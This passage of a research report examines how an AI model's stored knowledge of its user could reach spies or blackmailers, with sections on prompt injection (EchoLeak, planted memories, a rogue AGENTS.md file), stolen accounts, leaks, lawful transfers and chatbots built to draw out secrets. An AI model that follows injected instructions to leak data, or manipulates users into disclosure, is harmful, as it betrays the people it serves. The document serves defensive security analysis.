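| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking and compromising secrets | Confessions, requests for advice about a secret |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, gambling losses, unexplained wealth | Bank emails, budgets, repayment plans |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgment | Health questions, accounts of a bad night |
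| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs, misuse of prescriptions | Medical questions, treatment appointments |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability | Conversations about distress, a diagnosis saved in memory |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, whether or not anyone brought charges | Legal questions, letters from a court |
| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate disclosure | Work documents pasted into a private account |
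| L. Outside activities | Other work that conflicts with the job | Consulting offers, calendar entries |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised access or misuse of systems | Requests for help in getting round a restriction at work |

An assistant could hold something relevant to every row, but most people have nothing serious to record in most of them. The directive requires officials to weigh a person's whole life, including how long ago something happened and whether the person has dealt with it. Neither mental health counselling nor sexual orientation can by itself count against anyone.

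Only part of the list is about leverage. Officials must consider "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress" under every guideline, and guidelines B, D and E each describe the concern in their own wording. Guideline E comes close to defining blackmail material, covering activities that, "if known, could affect the person's personal, professional, or community standing". But much of the directive is about whether a person is honest and sensible enough to keep secrets at all. Even the passage on debt doesn't mention blackmail. Its concerns are that debt may show poor self-control and that people short of money are more likely to break the law to get some.

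Under the directive, a vulnerability can also end. An official can discount sexual behaviour that "no longer serves as a basis for coercion", and can give a person credit for steps to reduce their exposure. An assistant's record has no rule for discounting old vulnerabilities, so it may still include an affair long after the user's husband has found out and forgiven it, and may not mention that he knows.

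Guideline K differs from the rest because using the assistant can itself create the problem. An engineer who pastes confidential code into her private account has probably broken her employer's rules, and her chat history is proof of it. A handler who found that conversation could threaten her with it even if she had no debts and no affair. The RAND team noted that adversaries sometimes draw people into small offences on purpose, and the pasted code would give a handler much the same kind of leverage.

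### Phones, mailboxes and data brokers

Spies have had access to most of this information for years. A stolen mailbox can reveal a user's debts. An unlocked phone can contain messages to a lover, photographs, a location history, and very likely the assistant's app as well. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal records, can supply addresses and identify relatives without anyone stealing anything.

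For plain facts the objection is largely right, and the one direct comparison with older records supports it. Zaman and Garimella also had the Google and YouTube histories of 212 of their Indian donors, and ran the same guessing test on each source:

| Source | Age | Gender | Religion | Education | Income | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
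| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

ChatGPT conversations were the most revealing source for three attributes and the least revealing for religion. The sample was only 212 people, 174 of them men, so the smaller differences mean little. Overall, the conversations were about as revealing as an ordinary search history, which people have been leaving behind for more than twenty years. The study did not test phones, mailboxes or data brokers' files, and no published study seems to compare them with an assistant.

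An assistant's organized, searchable profile of its user also has less of an advantage over other stolen text than it once did. An outsider who stole ten years of email used to have to read it, but now a language model can read and summarize it.

Unlike the other sources, an assistant may have a record of things the user never told anyone else. When people write emails, they leave out what the recipient shouldn't know. The engineer's mailbox shows what she owes, and her phone shows whom she has been seeing, but only the assistant has her question about whether to confess, along with her reasons for and against. If she has also asked whether to leave her job, it has her complaints about the lab before she has raised them with anyone there. The 6% of Claude users who wanted personal guidance were asking this kind of question, about decisions they had not yet made. Only 22% of people in that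 study mentioned having sought support elsewhere, although the rest may not have brought it up.

A personal assistant could hold the same material as a diary or a therapist's notes, but unlike a diary, it can ask follow-up questions. Companion chatbots probably collect the most. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined chat histories donated by users and found that 60.8% of the conversations with high self-disclosure dealt with emotional distress and 17.5% with substance use.

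This suggests that a compromised assistant helps an attacker more with persuasion than with blackmail. A blackmailer needs a damaging fact and proof of it, and the lover's messages are better proof than a remark to a chatbot. Someone trying to persuade the engineer needs to know what she hopes for and resents. Her mailbox contains only hints of this, and a broker's file contains almost none. No experiment has tested this difference, and it would disappear for an employee who uses her assistant only for code and recipes.

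### Errors in the record

Some of what an assistant stores about its user is wrong. OpenAI gave staleness and correctness as reasons for rebuilding ChatGPT's memory. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for factual recall as 82.8%, up from 41.5% in 2024, so recall still fails about one time in six.

Other errors come from misreading the conversations. Role-play and games make up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, or about 10 million a day, and people also write fiction, ask on behalf of friends and share accounts with their families. Zaman and Garimella found first-person riddles that a careless reader could mistake for confessions. Anthropic found that some of the Claude conversations it had classed as counselling came from mental-health professionals drafting their paperwork. A thief who copied one of these professionals'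 accounts would find many pages about other people's depression.

An outsider who relies on a mistake like that may approach the wrong person, or threaten someone over a secret she doesn't have. She could ignore the threat or report it. But a false entry can still harm her, because a diagnosis or confession in her own assistant's memory looks authentic, and she would have trouble proving to an employer that it is false.

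## How an assistant's knowledge reaches an outsider

A handler can use an assistant's record only if someone other than the user can get it, which can happen in five main ways: prompt injection, theft of an account or device, failures by the provider or by add-on software, lawful transfer, and assistants built to extract secrets. Most publicly known incidents are researchers' demonstrations, accidents, and thefts for money.

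### Prompt injection

An outsider can use prompt injection without the user's password by putting text where the assistant will read it. If the assistant is connected to a mailbox, knowing the user's email address may be enough.

The weakness comes from how language models take in text. The developer's rules, the user's request and the email she wants summarised all reach the model as one long sequence, and the model predicts what should come next. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that any part of that sequence can therefore work as an instruction. Well-written conventional software keeps commands and data apart, so if a customer types a command into the "name" box of a form, the software stores it as a name instead of running it. Developers can train a model to prefer its user's wishes to a stranger's, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will.

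Users also want their assistants to act on what other people write. If a colleague's email asks for the agenda by Friday, the engineer may well want her assistant to send it. An assistant that ignored every request in every email would be safer but much less useful. The assistant therefore has to guess which requests its user would approve of, and an attacker can succeed by writing just one that it wrongly accepts.

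EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's work email and files. An outsider could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When she later asked Copilot about something at work, it could retrieve that email along with genuine documents, follow the instructions and leak private data to the outsider, without her clicking on anything. The flaw put at risk whatever Copilot could open for her. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

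Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, a month before the researchers published, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it targeted a real product, but it had no known victims.

A single successful prompt injection can affect later conversations if it is saved in an assistant's memory. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a malicious web page could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's conversations, across sessions, to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked the method used to send out the data, but Rehberger warned that web pages could still plant false memories.

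Agents that can run software add another danger. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* on an attack that relied on agents reading anything in a file called AGENTS.md, which developers use for instructions to coding agents. This is weaker evidence about leaked confidences than the two earlier cases because it concerns malware, but malware on an engineer's computer could copy her assistant's files.

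Providers can fix individual flaws quickly, as Microsoft did in about four months, but the general weakness remains. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from the user's own documents, filtering what goes into the model and what comes out, and giving the assistant only the access its work requires. Each of these measures has drawbacks. If Copilot ignores outside email, for example, it will sometimes miss the message that contains the answer. Natural language is also too flexible for a filter to check as strictly as it could check a date or an account number.

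A more dependable approach is to assume that some injections will succeed. The programmer Simon Willison has described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An assistant that lacks any one of the three can't leak secrets through an injection. Muse and Dots are useful largely because they have all three.

### Stolen accounts and devices

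A thief who can sign in as the user doesn't have to trick the assistant. Many such thefts begin with an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other valuable data from an infected computer. Criminals can rent one for as little as a few hundred dollars a month, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz.

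Infostealers also take session tokens, the data that keeps a browser signed in. A thief who copies a token can often enter the account without the password or the second login code. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that criminals are doing this to Claude users. These thieves wanted the victims' paid usage, but someone signed in as the user can ordinarily open her past conversations too.

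In Wiz's data, AI platforms accounted for about 5% of the stolen secrets. Most of those AI platform secrets were OpenAI API keys, which let a program run the models at the owner's expense but don't normally give access to chat history, so the figure is weak evidence about the exposure of private conversations. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes malware that takes keys and tokens from coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini, and some of these credentials have the same limit.

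The closest case to a stolen personal file involved OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about data-stealing malware, reported that such malware had copied one user's agent, including cryptographic keys, a description of how it should behave, and its memory files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* quotes the company calling the memory and behaviour files "a blueprint of the user's life".

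Hudson Rock inferred some of this. It wrote that the memory files "likely" held private messages, daily logs and calendar events, partly because the agent's instructions encouraged it to read and organise freely. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the malware was probably sweeping up standard passwords and keys and took the agent's files by accident, so the thief may not have known what they were. Hudson Rock expected malware developers to start looking for such files deliberately. Aoki's interest in coding assistants is a step in that direction, though it targets credentials rather than memories.

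A lab's own security may not help much here. IntelFusions notes that some of the malware was disguised as gaming software, which suggests that attackers are targeting developers' home computers. Those computers are often less protected than the ones at work, and they are where an engineer is most likely to ask an assistant about personal matters, such as her marriage.

Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up a login, is the other common way in. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that try to steal credentials or install malware by imitating ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude, which were not themselves at fault.

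Some phishing is more selective. In February 2026 a group posing as a senior Anthropic employee wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July the same group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited people to join an invented advisory committee or work on a Senate report. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group TA419 and describes it as aligned with China.

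Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, reported that the opening emails were harmless and that only people who replied received a link. The link led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that could capture both the password and the live session. Proofpoint did not say whether the group got into any accounts, and did not directly tie the group to the Chinese government. China has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage.

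*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group targeted fewer than ten people, and that Proofpoint concluded it wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. The targets were not lab staff, and no AI assistant was involved. But a capable group spent months on a handful of people in the same professional circles as lab staff, using a lab employee's name to win their trust. A mailbox is one of the first things people connect to an assistant, so a stolen Microsoft account would expose much of what the assistant can read.

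In an earlier campaign, in May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people connected to a single leading American AI organisation, according to Proofpoint research reported in Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024).

Mascellino (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that Proofpoint recommends using passkeys and checking unexpected approaches through a separate channel. A passkey is a login method tied to the genuine website, so a fake page gets nothing it can reuse. It does much less against an infostealer, which can copy the session token after a genuine login.

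### Failures by providers and add-ons

Sometimes an outsider needs only a web browser. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz contacted the company. People outside DeepSeek can't easily tell whether anyone else found the database before Wiz did.

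Users can also publish conversations without meaning to. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both let people share a conversation by creating a link to it. In the summer of 2025, journalists found that Google had indexed thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations, and then more than 370,000 from Grok. OpenAI had asked users to tick a box before search engines could find a chat, but many people seem to have misunderstood it, and the company removed the option. Even if a shared chat doesn't carry its author's name, it may still identify her through details such as a pasted CV.

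Browser extensions are a less visible risk. An extension with permission to read web pages can also read the assistant's page. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool marketed as protecting users' privacy, had been collecting their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. It and several sister extensions had more than eight million users. Neither the users nor the assistants' developers had made a technical mistake. The company had disclosed deep in its privacy policy that it collected the conversations and passed data on for marketing analysis.

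The allegations that Muse showed people other users' bank balances would also belong here if true. Providers usually fix such failures within days of hearing about them, but the fix doesn't remove copies already made. An employee whose conversation was in a search index for a month can't find out who read it.

### Lawful transfer

A provider can also hand over conversations when the law requires or permits it. To get them this way, an outsider needs a court order, an official demand or enough money to buy the company.

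Courts have already ordered the disclosure of chat histories on a large scale. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That order has since ended, but for several months OpenAI may have kept conversations that users had deleted. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The lawyers had to keep them confidential.

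Governments can demand an individual's chatbot records. The FBI's affidavit in the OpenAI recording-device case, for example, quotes messages from a chatbot account. Police usually want such records as evidence of a crime, but an intelligence service may want them as leverage. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and DeepSeek stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy. An American lab employee who confides in DeepSeek's app is therefore trusting that no Chinese agency will ask for her records. There is no public evidence that any agency has used such a demand to recruit lab staff.

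When a company is sold, the buyer can acquire the records of millions of people. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The sale as first proposed covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some of these users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Each chat came with a profile and an IP address, which can reveal the user's approximate location, and Character.AI also included a risk score for users it had flagged.

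Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But under the proposed terms, the buyer could pass the data on and would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. The first disclosed bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. The contract named no investors and allowed foreign investors, whose names would be disclosed only to Character.AI.

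The states were worried about privacy and children, and did not accuse the bidder of spying. But a contract that lets unnamed foreign investors acquire millions of intimate conversations would concern a counter-intelligence officer too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that Character.AI then disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bid, and that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder.

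The company's lawyers argue that its privacy policy already allows the transfer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official and a group of states had asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not insist, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the new owner will run the platform and that the chats are moving so that users can keep them. It rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. Accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

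Excluding minors is a real concession, but it does nothing for adults. Someone who told a companion character about her drinking in 2024 trusted the company as it was then, and could not have known who would own the conversation in 2027. Strong passwords don't help when the records are lawfully transferred. It helps if the provider keeps less data, fully erases what users delete, and encrypts the record so that the provider itself can't read it.

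### Assistants built to extract secrets

An outsider can also supply the assistant. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in a randomised experiment, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They built 12 chatbots from three openly available models and four sets of written instructions, and assigned each of 502 paid volunteers to one chatbot. The volunteers thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. The researchers told them its real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

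Software counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation. The researchers also took a sample of participants who admitted giving false information, and were able to confirm 40 cases, mostly by checking what people had told the chatbot against their recruitment profiles:

| Chatbot | Instructions | Personal information obtained | Confirmed cases of false information |
|---|---|---|---|
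| Benign | Chat normally | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal details | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Help first, then ask | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Help, respond with sympathy, then ask | Less than those two, but well above benign | 4 |

The paper's abstract calls the social approach the most effective. That is true of how people responded to the sympathetic chatbot, but it collected less information than the blunt ones. People saw it as less of a privacy risk than the other malicious versions, trusted it about as much as the benign one, and seldom lied to it. A handler who needs accurate information about one person without making her suspicious would probably prefer it, though a criminal collecting identities in bulk might not.

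More than 90% of the people who used a malicious chatbot gave it some personal data, compared with 24% of those who were offered a form instead. The largest of the three models also seemed to get more data than the smaller ones without making people much warier. All three were old by late-2026 standards, so a current model might be even more effective.

The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, which would hardly give anyone leverage. People revealed health conditions and income less often. The whole session took only about 20 minutes, and the participants had no reason to seek help with a real crisis. The experiment supports the claim that a chatbot can get people to say more than they otherwise would. It doesn't establish that a chatbot can get a cautious engineer to reveal an affair or a crime, and it didn't test a relationship that lasts for months.

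The hard part for an outsider is getting a particular person to adopt the chatbot. The outsider could imitate a well-known brand or use a store where anyone can publish a chatbot, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which had more than three million chatbots when Zhan and colleagues wrote their paper. An outsider might also alter an assistant that the target already trusts, as Rehberger did through its memory. Store reviewers would have trouble spotting a malicious chatbot from its questions, because a legitimate companion app also asks how its user is feeling and remembers the answer.

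### Bulk theft and targeted compromise

The exposed databases, the browser extensions and the Character.AI sale all involve many people, few of whom work at an AI lab, so an outsider with such a collection has to find the lab employees in it. Character.AI's roughly 19 million adult accounts equal about 7% of the number of American adults. At that rate, the staff of a 4,000-person lab would have around 280 accounts if they were typical. The real number could be much lower, since people abandon accounts or open several, and companion apps attract a young audience. An account under a nickname may also be hard to connect to anyone's job.

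AI makes this kind of sorting easier. In November 2026, researchers at Cisco Talos described VOLTA, an infostealer that passes stolen data to an AI model, which profiles the victim and ranks their assets (Markovic, 2026, *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data*). *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026) reports that the data ranges from passwords to Uber Eats receipts. VOLTA's operators are looking for money, but sorting the same data by employer would be no harder. No one has reported a criminal doing so to find lab staff.

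Bulk theft suits criminals because they can profit from almost anyone. They can drain accounts, sell logins, or demand money from each person whose records they stole, as happened after the breach of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. A criminal might never notice that the stolen data included an AI researcher's secrets, or might ask her for a few thousand dollars when a foreign government would have paid far more. Most of this is within reach of the second and third classes of attacker in RAND's framework, professional opportunists and crime syndicates.

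Targeted compromise starts with a person whose access the outsider already wants. The outsider can use phishing, prompt injection or a custom-built chatbot, and the material is likely to be more recent than anything in a leaked database. This approach takes more effort per person, and each attempt may alert the target, who can warn her employer. It suits a state, which has the patience for it and a use for what a lab employee can provide. The two Proofpoint campaigns, each with fewer than ten targets, are the best evidence that capable groups work this way around AI organisations.

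The division isn't strict. A state can buy or steal data in bulk, and a criminal with rented malware can target one engineer if a buyer has offered enough for her access. An intelligence service might learn of a lab employee's debts from an old leak and only then take an interest in her current assistant. A lab that watches only for targeted attacks on its staff would miss the leak, which could happen at a company it has no dealings with, years before the employee joined.

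## Blackmail: how it recruits insiders and how often it works

An outsider who has learned the engineer's secrets still has to get her to cooperate. The engineer could instead confess to her husband, go to her employer or the police, or ignore the message and hope nothing happens. The blackmailer also has less leverage than it seems, because publishing the secret ends the threat. A victim's decision to cooperate depends largely on what she expects to happen if she refuses.

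### Vassall and Alsop

In the 1950s the KGB, the Soviet security service, set similar traps in Moscow for a British clerk and an American journalist. Both were gay, and sex between men was then a crime in the Soviet Union and in their own countries.

John Vassall arrived at the British embassy in 1954 as a clerk. The encyclopedia article *John Vassall* reports that he later said the snobbery of diplomatic life had left him isolated. A man who worked for the embassy, and secretly for the Soviets, befriended him. At a party arranged by the KGB, Vassall's hosts got him very drunk and photographed him with several men. The encyclopedia dates the party to 1954, but the official account described in The Independent's *Secrets revealed of gay 'honey trap' that made spy of Vassall* dates the trap to 1955.

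The KGB used the photographs to make him pass on secrets, and it also paid him regularly. He returned to London in July 1956, took a post at the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, and kept spying. In 1962 police found films of Admiralty files in a secret compartment in his flat. He received an 18-year prison sentence, as The National Archives' *Spies social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5* recounts. Most of his spying took place in London, where Soviet payments supplemented his government salary, and by then it would be hard to say whether fear or money kept him going.

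Joseph Alsop and his brother wrote a political column that appeared in more than 250 newspapers at its height, according to his niece Winthrop in *My Uncle's "Kompromat"*. Alsop visited Moscow in February 1957. The following month, CIA director Allen Dulles sent J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI a memorandum relaying Alsop's description of what happened there as "a carefully prepared, professional KGB frame up" (Dulles, 1957). After the frame-up, Soviet officers in Moscow and Leningrad drew him into long political conversations, in which they alluded to the Lubyanka, the KGB's headquarters and prison, and to the law against homosexuality. They didn't ask him for classified information, but he feared that they would later.

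Alsop signed nothing and wrote a long account of the affair as a safeguard. He left the Soviet Union after a day's delay. *Soviets Tried to Blackmail U.S. Journalist, Book Says*, a 1994 article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he rebuffed the KGB and told American intelligence officials, many of whom were close friends.

Those friends probably made a large difference. The New Republic's *Ben Bradlee* names two of them, Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, and Frank Wisner, head of the CIA's covert operations. They persuaded Alsop to write his account and send it to the FBI, hoping to weaken the threat. Vassall, a junior clerk, had no such protectors and could have expected to lose his job, and perhaps be prosecuted, if he had told his superiors. Alsop had no government post to lose, although his editors might have dropped him.

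Alsop also spoke up early. Dulles had the information about a month after the trap, and Alsop had given the KGB nothing. Once Vassall had handed over his first document, he could no longer report the photographs without also confessing to espionage. He also had to keep living in Moscow among the people who had trapped him, while Alsop could leave. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most, but an employer can influence two of them: whether a frightened employee has someone safe to tell, and how soon she tells them. The Independent quotes an MI5 file's judgment that the Vassall case "might have been avoided".

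When Alsop reported the trap, he asked for his account to go into a special file and stay out of the general ones. But Alterman, in *Reveals that he had evidence Joe Alsop was blackmailed*, writes that officials showed it to people in the military, Congress and the security bureaucracy, and that President Eisenhower made sure a copy reached his successor, John F. Kennedy. (Alterman describes the trap differently, as an arrest in a bathroom, but the Dulles memorandum was written within weeks of the event and is the better evidence on that point.) Alterman adds that a blackmail threat can work even if no one carries it out. Alsop's confession was meant to free him from Soviet pressure, but it gave American officials he wrote about material they could use to pressure him.

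In 1970 somebody sent the photographs to journalists in Washington, and Winthrop writes that they troubled her uncle, Joseph Alsop, for the rest of his life. But his career survived. In the CIA's *The Joseph Alsop Account* (1973), an agency official describes six years of cordial lunches with him and notes that Henry Kissinger was cultivating him too.

### A favour that becomes the threat

The KGB got its leverage from photographs. The RAND team noted that a recruiter can also draw someone into a small offence, for instance by asking for favours that seem harmless at first and then grow.

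*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, describes a case that followed this course. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, met the businessman Tai Shen Kuo at a party in 2006. Kuo was secretly collecting information for a Chinese official. He took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for trips and gambling in Las Vegas, and talked about a future partnership in a consulting firm. He first asked for public reports, then restricted documents, then classified ones. Kuo said the material was going to Taiwan, and Bergersen believed him.

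An FBI camera hidden in a rental car recorded Bergersen saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a report. Kuo reassured him that he would only take notes. Herbig reports no threat from Kuo, and Kuo may not have needed to make one, since Bergersen was already talking about the consequences of exposure.

Kuo took much longer to develop his other source, James Fondren. Fondren had recently retired from the Air Force when Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers for a supposed academic in Hong Kong, at $800 to $1,500 each. In 2001 Fondren returned to government work and regained his Top Secret clearance. He wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008, and some of the later ones contained classified information.

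An employee drawn in through a series of favours gains the most by reporting early, when she has done nothing worse than accept a few dinners, but that is also when she has the least reason to think anything is wrong. A stolen assistant record could help a recruiter choose a plausible first favour to ask of her. After a few months the recruiter would hardly need the record, because the favours she had done would be better leverage than most of what it contains.

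### How many insiders were coerced

Herbig examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences since 1947. The related offences include leaks, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets for a foreign power. She sorted the people by when they began and counted how often coercion was the only or main motive, and how often it played any part:

| Began | People | Coercion the only or main motive | Coercion any part of the motive |
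|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 209 | 5 | 11 |

Coercion was therefore the only or main motive for 2.4% of these people and some part of the motive for 5.3%. Money was the only or main motive for nearly half.

The category covers blackmail and other threats, such as threats against relatives. Coders chose the motives from published sources without interviewing anyone, and ranked them when a person had several. Herbig calls the ranking subjective. Bergersen's case shows the difficulty. Herbig gives money as the main motive in the Kuo affair, but the table has no column for the fear that may keep someone spying after a well-paid start. Coders applying the scheme to Vassall would have had to weigh the photographs against the payments.

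The decline in coercion after 1979 is probably real despite the small numbers. If the five mainly coerced spies had been scattered at random among the 209, the chance of all five landing in the earliest group would have been about 1 in 300. Herbig gives two plausible reasons for the decline. The Soviet bloc collapsed, so people in the West no longer had relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain, and growing acceptance of homosexuality made it less useful for blackmail. But she dates these changes mainly to the 1990s, and the Berlin Wall stood until late 1989, while coercion had already vanished as a main motive among people who began spying in the 1980s. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the number of people willing to spy for money in the 1980s.

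The finding of zero is also weaker evidence about recruited employees than it looks, because most of the people in the table volunteered. Of the 67 who began spying after 1989, about 40% were recruited, and foreign intelligence services recruited about 60% of those, or roughly 16 people. Even if the true share of mainly coerced spies were as high as one in six, a group of 16 could plausibly include none. A service that already has volunteers may also see no reason to risk making a threat.

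British figures also suggest that coercion is rarely the main motive. In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published a study of 120 insider cases. Hood's *The Insider Threat* gives the main motives as financial gain (47%), ideology (20%), desire for recognition (14%), loyalty to friends, family or country (14%) and revenge (6%). These shares add up to 101% because of rounding, so coercion could have been the main motive in no more than one or two cases.

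Some coerced people may be counted in the loyalty category, since a man who steals because someone has threatened his brother is also acting out of loyalty to his family. NPSA, which has since taken over the centre's work, advises employers to consider whether staff could be "motivated or coerced through loyalty to family or country". It also says the study found that 76% of cases were self-initiated and 6% involved deliberate infiltration. The remaining 18%, about 22 cases, would include anyone an outsider recruited after they joined.

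Hood, a former government adviser on protective security, describes the 120 cases as British, while CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* mentions cases from the UK and overseas. The study covered many industries and kinds of harm, so it is less specific to espionage than Herbig's but perhaps closer to the mix of problems a private company faces.

Both studies count only people who were caught, which could distort the share of coerced insiders in either direction. Capable insiders of any kind may escape detection, and blackmailed ones have an extra reason to hide because they are also protecting the original secret. But frightened people may make poor spies and get caught more often than calm ones. After an arrest, some spies will falsely claim they were threatened because it sounds better than greed, while others will hide a real threat to protect the secret behind it.

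Failed approaches are missing altogether. A 2020 experiment described in *Economic Espionage*, by the American research organisation MITRE, gives some idea of how many might go unreported. MITRE sent employees three messages based on ones foreign recruiters had used, each more obvious than the last. Employees reported no more than 39% of these incidents. The messages were attempts at recruitment that exposed nobody's secrets. Employees facing real blackmail might report more often because the danger is obvious, or less often because they are ashamed.

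These base rates also measure only the share of known insiders who were coerced, about 1 in 20 at most in Herbig's data. A lab would most like to know what share of threatened people give in. That share could be far higher or lower, and nobody has measured it for espionage.

### What happened to people whose records were stolen

A very large extortion attempt in Finland gives a rough measure of that second share, though the extortionist wanted money. In November 2018 Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the systems of the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and downloaded its patient database. In October 2020, after the company refused to pay a ransom, patients began receiving emails that threatened to publish what they had told their therapists unless they paid €200 in bitcoin, rising to €500 if they delayed.

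In 2024, the district court convicted Kivimäki of more than 20,000 attempts to extort patients and 20 completed extortions, so about one patient in a thousand is known to have paid. Others may have paid without telling anyone, but even if ten times as many paid, 99% of the patients refused a demand that many of them could have afforded.

These victims were in an unusually good position to refuse. The story was on the front pages, the police told people not to pay, and thousands of others had received the same email. Some of the records were already online, so a payment couldn't buy much. A lab employee who gets a private message about her affair has none of these advantages. Her blackmailer has also chosen her, and can give her far more attention than someone sending bulk emails can give each recipient.

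Refusing to pay did not protect the patients, because Kivimäki put the details of about 33,000 people on the internet (Kaleva, *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu*, 2026). The Helsinki Court of Appeal released him in autumn 2025 to await its decision. In February 2026 it raised his sentence to six years and eleven months, and on 13 July the Supreme Court refused him leave to appeal. He was still free at that point. Police issued a wanted notice, and his lawyer thought he was abroad. The patients can get €1,000 to €2,000 in compensation for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their notes were (Piiroinen, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*, 2026).

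The theft from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, involved many more people. In the summer of 2015 hackers demanded that its owner close the site, and when it stayed open they published data from more than 30 million accounts. Other criminals then used the data to send users extortion emails, which were still going out in 2020. A pastor in New Orleans killed himself within days of the leak, and his family said he had mentioned it in his suicide note.

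The thousands of US military and government email addresses in the Ashley Madison data would have interested an intelligence service most, because each seemed to link a secret affair to someone with access. But Ashley Madison hadn't checked that users owned the addresses they entered, so some of these people had never visited the site.

There is no public case of a foreign service recruiting anyone with the Vastaamo or Ashley Madison files. The known harm from both breaches was distress, extortion for money and, in some cases, death. Both sets of files have been freely available to any government for years, so the lack of a public case is some evidence that none used them to recruit, though a successful recruitment might well have stayed secret.

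### What AI changes about the work

Kivimäki sent his victims much the same email. Writing each of them a personal threat would have required reading their notes. At 20 minutes a patient, 33,000 patients would take 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. A language model could read the notes in a small fraction of that time and draft a different message for each person.

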